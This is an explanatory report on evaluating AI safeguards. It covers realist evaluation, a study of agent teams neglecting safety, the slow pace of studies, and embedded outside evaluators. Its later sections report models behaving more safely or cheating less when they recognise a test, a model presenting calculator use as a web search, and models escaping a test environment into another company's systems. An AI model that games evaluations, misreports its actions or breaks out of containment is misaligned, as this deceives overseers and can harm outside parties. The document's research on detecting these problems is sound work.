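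Agreement with human experts can be a misleading measure of AI accuracy too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and hospital staff extracted the same information from patients' records. Nearly half of their disagreements came from human mistakes, so scoring the AI by its agreement with staff would have counted those correct answers as errors.

A substitute is safe to use when the safeguard affects the harm only by changing the substitute. In the emergency-flag example, suppose the company uses the number of users who get a call as its substitute for timely care. Calls rise after it hires a night nurse, but some users who would once have called an ambulance now wait for the nurse to ring, so they reach hospital later. Care has become less timely even though calls have risen, and more data on calls would not reveal this. The company can check for this problem by measuring both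 calls and arrival times in one trial, and repeating the check when it changes the safeguard.

Nobody can run that check for an engineered epidemic, so Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how laboratory results should change estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters knew the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. If a repeat found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their initial estimate. These are opinions, and the same group had just overestimated how much AI would help. But recording them before the next trial gives policymakers an explicit link between its result and the harm they want to prevent.

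## Realist evaluation of where and for whom a safeguard works

A trial of the emergency-flag safeguard would average its effect across every clinic, shift and user. But the nurse's calls may do a lot of good in one clinic and none in another, and a third clinic that wants to copy the safeguard needs to know which of the two it resembles. Realist evaluators try to help it find out by explaining why the results differ.

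Pawson and Tilley, who developed realist evaluation, argued that a program changes people only indirectly, by offering them resources or opportunities. How people respond depends on their circumstances. This response is the mechanism, which Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2016) define in *RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations* as "underlying changes in the reasoning and behaviour of participants".

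*Realist randomised controlled trials* (Bonell et al., 2012) recounts a case from Pawson and Tilley in which an experiment in Minneapolis found that police received fewer repeat calls about domestic violence when they had arrested the suspect. Later studies in other cities gave mixed results, and some suggested that arrest made further violence more likely. Pawson and Tilley's explanation was that arrest shames people into changing where community norms are strong, but is less effective where they are weak. If so, the average effect across all the cities would be of little use to the police chief of any one of them.

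### What cameras do in a car park

Their best-known example, cameras in car parks, came from Tilley's earlier study *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV* (1993), which listed nine ways cameras might reduce car crime. Cameras might help police catch thieves or frighten thieves away. They might also help guards get to the right spot, remind drivers to lock their cars, or attract more drivers, whose presence deters thieves.

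Each of these mechanisms would work only in certain car parks. Catching thieves helps a great deal if one person commits all of a car park's 1,000 thefts a year, but very little if 1,000 people commit one each. Attracting more drivers can't help a commuter car park that is already full by half past eight.

Tilley then compared these possibilities with crime records from six English towns and districts. In Lewisham, the pictures were too blurred to identify anyone, and there had been no arrests after 18 months, but recorded car crimes fell from 24 to 6 between matching periods before and after installation. In Bradford, thefts from cars fell by 68% in the car park with cameras and rose in the surrounding streets, again without an arrest. The cameras can't have worked by removing thieves if they hardly ever led to an arrest.

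The neatest evidence came from a leisure centre in Bilston, near Wolverhampton. Its single camera covered the car park during opening hours and then turned to the roof, where burglars had been getting in. Before the camera arrived, 17 of 22 car crimes took place before 8 p.m., compared with 5 of 13 afterwards. This fits the idea that thieves noticed where the camera was pointing. A shift this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but use of the leisure centre also fell by 28%, which may explain part of the drop.

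In Hartlepool, car parks with cameras did better at first than those without, but after about nine months thefts from cars there began to follow the local trend again. Thieves may have learned that the risk of being caught was smaller than it looked.

Tilley had to rely on other people's records, so he often couldn't tell the remaining mechanisms apart. For example, Bradford had repainted its car park and improved the lighting, which may also have deterred thieves. According to LCCSA's *CCTV schemes in city and town centres have little effect on crime* (2009), a later review of 44 camera studies by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, found the largest benefits in car parks, especially when cameras were combined with better lighting and guards. The review found no significant effect in town centres.

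### From a hunch to a test

The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation, updated in 2025, describes a four-step cycle in which evaluators work out the theory behind a program, turn it into context-mechanism-outcome configurations, collect data on them, and revise the theory. It also includes practitioners' advice to give each configuration a short name and write it as one ordinary sentence.

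The data must be able to prove a configuration wrong. The guide's example is a study of property marking, in which householders put identifying marks on their valuables. Marking might make stolen goods harder to sell, help convict burglars, help police return the goods, or deter burglars. The researcher chose three fairly isolated villages, publicised the scheme heavily, and had a police officer visit every house. If marking didn't reduce burglary there, it was unlikely to do so anywhere. Burglaries fell, and the evidence mostly favoured deterrence. The researcher then suggested that burglars might have been deterred by the stickers in people's windows rather than by the marks themselves, a hypothesis the next study could test.

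Realists compare outcomes between groups with different combinations of context and mechanism, rather than between a treatment group and a control group as in a trial, according to *Realist evaluation* by TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* says that evaluators finally decide which combination best explains the pattern of outcomes and compare it with their initial theory.

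Readers can check a realist evaluation only if the report explains how the evaluators reached their findings. Wong and colleagues asked a panel of 35 experts what such a report should contain, and the panel agreed on 20 items over three rounds. Under these standards, evaluators should describe their initial theory, say how each kind of data supported, refuted or refined it, and link their findings to configurations of context, mechanism and outcome. The items cover only reporting, so a badly designed evaluation could satisfy all 20. They would still help a reader notice that an evaluator had replaced the original theory without explanation.

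The guide advises against realist evaluation when a program is truly simple, when nobody has outcome data, or when the only question is the average effect. A company deciding whether to launch the emergency-flag safeguard everywhere at once may need only the average effect. It needs a realist evaluation if it wants to know where to launch first, or what to change at a clinic where the safeguard isn't working.

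### Day shifts and night shifts

The 200 flags on real emergencies came from two shifts with very different results. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Shift | Flags | Reviewed in time | Acted on | Share of timely reviews that led to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100 | 95 | 80 | 84% |
| Night | 100 | 65 | 40 | 62% |

The overall fidelity score of 60% describes neither shift. But "night" isn't an explanation, because nurses don't become careless when it gets dark. An evaluator has to find out what is different about nights. Suppose most night flags are false alarms, because people who can't sleep send the chatbot frightening messages about minor complaints. The evaluator might then write two configurations:

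- **Trusted alarm.** Where few flags are false alarms (context), nurses expect a flag to be real (mechanism), so they read it carefully and call the user (outcome).
- **Crying wolf.** Where many flags are false alarms (context), nurses stop believing them (mechanism), so they neglect flags or close them without calling (outcome).

A rival explanation is staffing alone. The clinic has one nurse at night, who also answers the telephone. She trusts the flags as much as her daytime colleagues do, but she opens many of them late and has no time to make every call.

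Both explanations fit the table, and interviews may not settle the matter, since nurses have reason to blame false alarms.

The evaluator needs a case where the explanations predict different results. On some nights a second nurse is on duty, so each nurse has as much time per flag as she would by day, but the share of false alarms stays high. On those nights, nurses should act on about 84% of the flags they review in time if staffing is the whole problem, while the figure should stay near 62% if distrust is the problem. By the formula used earlier for trials, the evaluator would need about 57 such flags in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

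The answer affects what the company should buy. Using the average action rate of 75%, the process evaluation estimated that adding a night nurse would lead to action on about 26 of the 35 flags that waited until morning. At the night rate of 62%, the figure would be only about 22. But if staffing is the whole problem, the extra nurse would also give her colleague time to make calls. The number of flags acted on at night could then rise from 40 in every 100 to 84, a gain of 44.

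The evaluator can test this explanation further at other clinics. If false alarms cause the neglect, a clinic that gets many of them by day should show the night pattern by day. Suppose nurses at one such clinic call nearly everyone instead. The evaluator finds that the clinic tells them what happened to each user, so they know that some unlikely flags were real. The revised configuration would be that false alarms make nurses distrust flags where they never learn how cases end. The evaluator should test it at a new clinic, because it was written to fit this one.

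### Twelve organisations and their AI projects

*Beyond technical adequacy* (2025), published in the journal *Evaluation*, applies ideas from realist evaluation and two other schools of evaluation to AI. Its author, Caroline Gans Combe, studied 12 organisations in an international mentoring program on responsible AI. She drew on interviews with 18 people and 96 hours of observed mentoring sessions.

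Some of her findings show that an average can hide large differences between groups of users. One team built an animated figure that translates into sign language, and it scored 94% for technical accuracy. A project manager reported that rural deaf people thought it signed like someone from the city. The team then found that 78% of the figure's training data came from urban signers.

Gans Combe also offers three configurations about how organisations came to evaluate their AI more broadly. In hierarchical organisations, for example, new methods took hold when senior leaders endorsed them, but met resistance when technical staff introduced them without approval.

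The study supports treating these configurations as hypotheses worth testing, but it can't show that they are right, because she appears to have drawn them from the same cases that illustrate them and reports no test against a rival explanation. Leaders may have endorsed methods that already had money and staff behind them, in which case the endorsement might have done little. The organisations had also volunteered for mentoring, so they were probably unusually willing to change. The outcome in these configurations is whether an organisation adopted a way of evaluating AI, so they give no evidence about whether anyone was safer.

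### When a team of agents neglects safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to testing a mechanism, although it isn't presented as a realist evaluation. It investigates why a group of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. They had to choose between protecting patients and staying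 within the budget.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another. On the first task, building software to detect sepsis, the share of cases caught with Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

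Srinivasan and colleagues proposed that the mechanism was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem than it would alone. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents.

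They also tried changes to the team. The table gives the average results on the sepsis task across all five models:

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain that testing, noticing and fixing account for |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with one agent | 24 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 | 6% |
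| Use both the lead and the document | 32 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat could be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The safety lead had the authority to change any file. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious without making them test more.

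These results also varied with the model. Naming a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 79 percentage points with Mythos Preview but made almost no difference with Opus 4.1. Similarly, one set of instructions had helped Claude but not GPT-4o in the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

Because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random, the gains are good evidence that the changes work on this task. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. They acknowledge that the 84% isn't a causal estimate, because they only observed which teams ran tests and made fixes. The AI that read the transcripts also had each team's results, which may have biased its coding, although it had to support every judgement with a quotation. On the recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

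Catching more cases isn't always better, either. Software that treated every patient would score perfectly on safety and cost four times the budget.

### Whether software can have a mechanism

Wong and colleagues define mechanisms by participants' reasoning. This definition suits nurses, who can lose trust in an alarm, but is harder to apply to software agents. Astbury and Leeuw's *Unpacking Black Boxes* (2010) defines mechanisms more broadly to include any underlying entity, process or structure that produces outcomes in a particular context. By this definition, a software agent can have mechanisms whether or not it reasons as a person does.

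Naming an agent's behaviour after a human mechanism can mislead, because the same behaviour may have a different cause. A bystander at an accident may fail to act because they feel less responsible when others are watching, while an agent may fail to act because its training taught it to follow instructions closely and its instructions covered only one part of the software. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore define diffusion of responsibility by what agents do, without assuming that they feel anything.

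An evaluator could test separately whether narrow instructions and the presence of teammates contribute to the neglect. The first test could give one agent a single part of the job, with the other parts already finished and no teammates. If that agent also ignores the safety of the whole, narrow instructions are enough to explain the neglect. A second test could keep the instructions the same and vary the number of teammates. If the neglect grows with the size of the team, the presence of others matters as well.

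The distinction affects the remedy. If narrow instructions cause the neglect, a developer could ask one agent to test the whole product and might not need to give it authority over the others. Realist methods work well enough for software, since an evaluator can still propose a mechanism and look for evidence against it, but decades of research on why people behave as they do don't automatically apply.

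### Too many explanations

Critics of realist evaluation have three main complaints about its rigour, and the first is that contexts and mechanisms are hard to tell apart. Astbury and Leeuw cite a survey that found 24 definitions of "mechanism" in the work of 21 authors. The government guide defines a mechanism as a program's resources combined with people's response to them, but its example of a spark that sets off gunpowder doesn't fit that definition. The example calls the spark the mechanism and treats the powder's capacity to explode as something else, although the spark is only the resource under the guide's definition.

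The same confusion can arise with the nurses' distrust, which is a mechanism while false alarms are creating it. If the company then installs a better detector, the distrust left over from the old one becomes part of the context. An evaluator can manage this by stating which program and period a configuration covers. A configuration whose parts mean nearly the same thing is harder to fix. For example, Gans Combe gives formal authority as the mechanism in hierarchical organisations, but formal authority is much of what makes an organisation hierarchical.

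The number of possible configurations also grows quickly. The guide describes a realist review on holding schools accountable to their communities that identified 11 mechanisms and 11 categories of context, or 121 possible pairs. In the emergency-flag example, five yes-or-no features of a shift would produce 32 kinds of shift, so the 200 flags would average about six per kind, far too few to compare.

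With so many possible configurations, an evaluator can nearly always find one that fits the results afterwards. Tilley could explain the fading effect in Hartlepool by saying that thieves had learned the cameras were harmless. If the effect had lasted, he could have said that they were still afraid. Statistical tests don't prevent this, because an evaluator who checks 20 false configurations at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of seeming to confirm at least one. As in process evaluation, the best defence is to commit to a few predictions in advance, which Tilley also recommended.

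### Realist trials

Bonell and colleagues agree with Pawson and Tilley that evaluators should ask what works for whom, but object to their rejection of randomised trials. They argue that without a comparison group that resembles the treated group, a realist account can be plausible and entirely wrong. Suppose HIV infections fall most in the South African villages that receive a loan and education program. Those villages may already have been the most determined to reduce infections, or their rates may have been unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Bonell and colleagues also point out that most of Pawson and Tilley's examples use comparison groups, though not randomly assigned ones.

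The objection applies to comparing nights with one nurse to nights with two. Managers may add a nurse when they expect a busy night, so those nights could differ in other ways.

Bonell and colleagues propose the realist randomised trial. Researchers would test a program's components both separately and together, measure the steps through which the program is supposed to work, and coordinate studies across different settings. They would form hypotheses from interviews and test them with later measurements. The aim would be to judge one program and also to develop a theory that remains useful when circumstances change.

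For the night shift, a company could randomly assign clinics to four arrangements. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that a second nurse means every flag gets a timely review:

| Arrangement | Acted on per 100 night flags, if distrust is the problem | If staffing is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse, usual false alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Second nurse, usual false alarms | 62 | 84 |
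| One nurse, fewer false alarms | At least 55 | At least 40 |
| Second nurse, fewer false alarms | 84 | 84 |

The row with a second nurse and the usual false alarms best distinguishes the explanations. Reducing false alarms also saves the nurse time, so an improvement from that change wouldn't rule out staffing as the explanation. The company would have to keep each arrangement going for months, because nurses who have learned to distrust the flags won't regain their trust after one night with few false alarms.

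Many realists rejected the idea of realist randomised trials. In *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories*, Jamal and colleagues (2015) described how to build and test configurations within a trial. Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) replied in *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?* that realists and trial researchers understand causation in fundamentally different ways. They thought the trial's designers had confused mechanisms with program activities and with statistical mediation, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured step. The 84% in *Aligning AI Teams* shows that teams did worse where nobody tested or fixed the software. It doesn't explain why nobody did, so by that standard it doesn't identify a mechanism.

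Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, answered that they share the realist view that programs provide resources and that local people's use of those resources can trigger mechanisms. Porter, McConnell and Reid (2017), in *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials*, took a third position. They agreed that trials can't be combined with Pawson and Tilley's approach, but thought that trials were compatible with critical realism, a related philosophy.

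A more practical objection is that a trial may not include enough different settings. Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022) discuss this objection in *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*, which looks back on their trial of an anti-bullying program in 40 English secondary schools with more than 6,000 pupils. If evaluators divide 40 schools equally between two groups and then among four kinds of school, each comparison has only five schools in each group. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, a 2025 review, found only one realist trial that had been carried out.

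Sample size is much less of a problem with software agents. The analysis of the sepsis task used 1,054 runs across five models and six ways of organising the work, so it already resembles the kind of trial Bonell and colleagues proposed. A company whose safeguard depends on nurses may have only a dozen clinics. It can't test 32 kinds of shift, but it could choose the crying-wolf configuration in advance and run each of the four arrangements in three clinics. Three clinics per arrangement would still be too few for a precise estimate, so the company should also check whether nurses' decisions about individual flags change as the configuration predicts.

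## Speed, gaming and the independence of evaluators

A trial of the four night-shift arrangements would take months, and the chatbot's underlying model would probably change before the trial ended. Evaluators of schools and clinics seldom face this problem, because a curriculum or a counselling service stays much the same during a study.

### Slow studies of fast-changing products

England's health service has tried to evaluate AI products at this slower pace. Its AI in Health and Care Award allocated more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024 to tools such as software that reads mammograms or predicts which patients will miss appointments. Independent teams evaluated the 13 technologies closest to routine use. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* collects their lessons and recommends at least two years for an evaluation at several sites. Teams needed several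 months to plan and get approvals, several more to learn how each site already worked, and several more for staff to get used to the technology.

Two years may be optimistic. Only 4 of the 13 evaluations had interim results when reviewers gathered these lessons, mostly in early 2023, so the advice draws more on experience of planning studies than of finishing them.

Only two teams planned randomised trials, both of which would randomise whole sites. The rest compared results before and after the technology arrived, and some added similar sites without it. Some technologies were already in use, and some project teams didn't want to delay a launch for a trial. NHS England also considers before-and-after designs better suited to AI because suppliers can update their products during the study. But in one interim report, the evaluators couldn't tell whether more stroke patients were having clots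 removed because of the software or because of a national increase.

AI companies release models much faster than this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that covers at least four versions of its main reasoning model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had followed by June. At that rate, about ten new versions would appear during a two-year study. The Center for Global Development warns that by the time researchers publish a trial, the model they tested may no longer be available.

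### Evaluating something that outlasts the model

An evaluator can study the safeguard's function instead of one version of its software. In the emergency-flag example, only two of the five steps depend directly on the model: the user mentions the key symptom, and the software flags it. The three human steps succeed together in 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 51%, of cases. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Suppose a new model asks better questions, so 80% of users mention the symptom instead of 70%. The evaluator can measure this quickly and reuse the older figures for the rest:

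0.80 × 0.95 × 0.51 = 0.388

The estimated success rate rises from 33.9% to 38.8% without a new study of the nurses. But the 51% is out of date if the new model also sends the nurses more false alarms.

The company therefore needs to decide in advance which changes make old results unreliable. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests asking whether the people served or their alternatives have changed, whether the product has changed considerably, and whether users respond to it differently. For the emergency-flag safeguard, a list of triggers might look like this:

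| Change | What the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or new standing instructions | The detector test, plus a check of real conversations |
| Flags per nurse rise by a quarter | The fidelity check on timely reviews and calls |
| Fewer users answer the nurse's calls | Interviews with users, and the count of those who seek care |
| Launch in a new country or language | The process evaluation, then a trial |
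| Other services start urging the same users to seek care | A trial with a group that doesn't have the safeguard |
| Someone dies after a nurse misses a flag | An investigation of the whole chain |

Such a list doesn't cover changes that nobody thought of. Many small updates can also add up to a different product without any of them setting off a trigger, so it makes sense to set a date for a full evaluation as well.

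IDinsight proposes that companies run A/B tests between full evaluations, randomly giving some users the current version and others a new one. Companies would add each gain to the effect they found in the original trial. If the final outcome takes too long to measure, they would use an earlier sign that the trial has linked to that outcome.

These short cycles don't measure what would happen without the product. Suppose the original trial found that the safeguard cut missed care from 40% to 26.4%, a gain of 13.6 points, and two updates each cut it by another 2 points, to 22.4%. The company would claim a total gain of 17.6 points. Suppose also that people's phones have since begun to urge anyone with worrying symptoms to seek help, so only 30% would now miss care without the safeguard. Its real effect is now 7.6 points (30 − 22.4). The A/B tests can't reveal this because everyone in them has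 some version of the safeguard.

Errors also accumulate. If each estimate has a margin of error of 3 points, the sum of nine independent estimates has a margin of 3 × √9, or 9 points. A company that keeps every version that looks better will keep some that looked better only by chance. IDinsight acknowledges that adding up gains in this way requires strong assumptions.

For dangerous capabilities, one of the researchers behind the Active Site laboratory trial proposes something similar in an essay for METR (2026), with a large trial about twice a year to show how far to trust the benchmarks that companies run on every model. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but it took four people's full attention for more than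 a year.

Under the proposal, a company might run a higher risk for some months until the next trial. The essay therefore limits the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards afterwards, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights.

Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluator, went further in accepting constant change. In developmental evaluation, which he began to describe in the 1990s, the evaluator joins a team that is still inventing its program and supplies evidence as the team makes decisions. At the chatbot company, she might read 20 flags a week, notice that nurses can't see the decisive message, and watch what they do once engineers change the screen. She would find such problems long before a trial could reveal them. But without a comparison group or a fixed program, she couldn't report the program's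 effect. She would also be a poor judge of whether the safeguard works, because she would have helped design it.

A flexible plan can keep a study going but leave its original question unanswered. One NHS team planned to compare four sites using AI for chest scans with four that weren't. It had recruited only two sites when it learned that clinicians there weren't using the software's output to guide care. The team switched to comparing the software's output with clinicians' past assessments, and to asking 60 clinicians how they would use it. Their answers might help predict how the software would affect patients, but they can't replace observing those effects.

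### Gaming by people

Donald Campbell, who wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, argued in a 1976 paper that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. This is known as Campbell's law. In one of his examples, schools in the US city of Texarkana paid a contractor according to pupils' test scores, and the contractor taught the pupils the answers to particular test questions.

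AI developers face similar temptations because benchmark scores affect releases and sales. Even without cheating, a team that tries ten changes to a model and keeps whichever one raises the score will gradually fit the model to the test, and the model's real abilities may improve less than its score.

Campbell was describing people who know what a measurement is for. Products don't usually react to measurement unless someone designs them to. Volkswagen's engineers did this by writing software that recognised emissions tests and made diesel cars run more cleanly during them. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model may learn this from training data about people, such as students who guess what an examiner wants.

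### Models that recognise a test

Fan and colleagues gave models harmful requests with and without a description of the safety test they were taking. With the description, the share of safe responses rose from 55% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 1% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed for the smallest models.

Newer models are also quite good at spotting tests without a description. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 746 as tests or real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their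 results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer.

Studies disagree about what models do with this knowledge. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how OpenAI agents react when they come across a warning or restriction during a long task. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect explanations.

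Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to behave differently just because it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave it a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They also show how quickly results become outdated, since peralice had reported only four days earlier that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

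Mentioning a test may make models comply with fewer harmful requests simply because it makes the request sound serious. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 smaller open-weight models. The models complied with 18.0% of them on average, but with only 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the models behaved well only for examiners, they should have complied more often when told that the situation was real.

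Anthropic tracks how often recognising a test influences its models' choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs of this influence in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the report hardly estimates whether recognition made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

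Average scores can't settle how much difference recognition makes, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves. A simple formula shows why. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

average score = *r* × score when it recognises a test + (1 − *r*) × score when it doesn't

Suppose a model behaves safely in 95% of tests and recognises 90% of them as tests. It might behave safely 95% of the time whether or not it recognises a test. Or it might always behave safely when it recognises a test and only half the time when it doesn't, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 is also 0.95. The second model would be much more dangerous to users. An evaluator could tell the two apart with another set of equally difficult tests that the model recognises only 10% of the time. The first model would still behave safely in 95% of these tests, but the second would do so in only 55%.

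### Measuring without being noticed

Social scientists have long tried to avoid reactivity by measuring things that people do anyway. *Unobtrusive Measures*, a 1966 book that Campbell wrote with three colleagues, describes a museum in Chicago where staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. The wear was evidence of the exhibit's popularity, and it came from visitors who were not trying to impress a researcher.

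OpenAI does something comparable by replaying conversations. It takes recent chats from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last response and has a new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost all the items in some traditional tests.

The replays also predict behaviour fairly well. OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before it released GPT-5.4, and made predictions for earlier models retrospectively. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages might be estimated at 15 or about 7. The largest errors were about tenfold. The method would also have caught GPT-5.1's habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

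OpenAI doesn't expect replays of ordinary conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which excludes most catastrophic misuse. A replay also covers only one response. If a new health chatbot asks a better question, no user answers it, so the replay can't show whether the user would have mentioned the key symptom or what a nurse would have done next. To learn that, the company still needs records of real use.

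Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether about 100,000 conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 could be used instead. For the three newest OpenAI models tested, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. But errors were about 37 times larger for bad behaviour involving longer tasks and tools than for other kinds, so the public data work worst for agents, which people are now starting to rely on.

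### When developers evaluate their own work

OpenAI's figures for the accuracy of its replays are a developer's evaluation of its own method. Program evaluators have reason to be wary of such results. Petrosino and Soydan (2005) analysed 300 randomised trials of programs to reduce crime and found consistently and substantially larger effects when the evaluators were heavily involved in designing and running the program. In education, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found that studies developers had carried out or commissioned reported substantially larger effects than independent ones.

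The criminologist Manuel Eisner discussed two explanations in 2009. The cynical view is that developers' interests influence how they design, analyse and report their studies. The "high fidelity" view is that developers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the program properly. Wolf and colleagues found evidence that the programs developers evaluated weren't simply better ones, but that doesn't rule out better delivery. Either way, a buyer should expect a smaller effect than the developer reports. If the cynical view is right, the reported effect is exaggerated, and if the high fidelity view is right, an ordinary site may not reproduce it.

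The NHS award paid for independent evaluators but left suppliers with much of the control. Officials commissioned the evaluations after choosing the projects, when suppliers had already planned their deployments. This sometimes limited which sites evaluators could use, whether they could randomise, and how long they had to collect data. Suppliers also led the projects, and some hospitals lacked the time or motivation to take part. Outside scrutiny was still useful, because some evaluators found accuracy results that differed from those the company had reported.

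### Outsiders inside AI companies

Until this year, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models through a developer interface before release. This summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

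Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let some evaluators work inside the company:

| Evaluator and host | When | Length | Staff | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | Three weeks | One | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Six days | A few | The Hugging Face incident |
| METR at Anthropic | Announced October 2026 | Ongoing | Six | The risks of Anthropic's models |
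| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Four months | Six | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Six weeks | Part of its team | OpenAI's own tests of alignment |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two earliest visits. METR's one evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. The OpenAI investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

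The newer arrangements are longer, but the companies still set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and lets it publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

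OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research as assessors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo had secured the right to describe the limits of its work publicly. If an evaluator lacks that right, readers could mistake its failure to find a problem for evidence that none exists.

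An evaluator who owns no shares in a company still depends on it for access, and may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Working beside the company's staff for months could also make evaluators more sympathetic to them, as it could in developmental evaluation. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control, and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They point out that inspectors already work on site at banks and nuclear plants. But those inspectors have legal powers, while embedded AI evaluators mostly rely on voluntary agreements. The law is starting to require some outside scrutiny. Illinois now requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules.

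### What becomes of the results

Even an evaluator with full access may have no effect on what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

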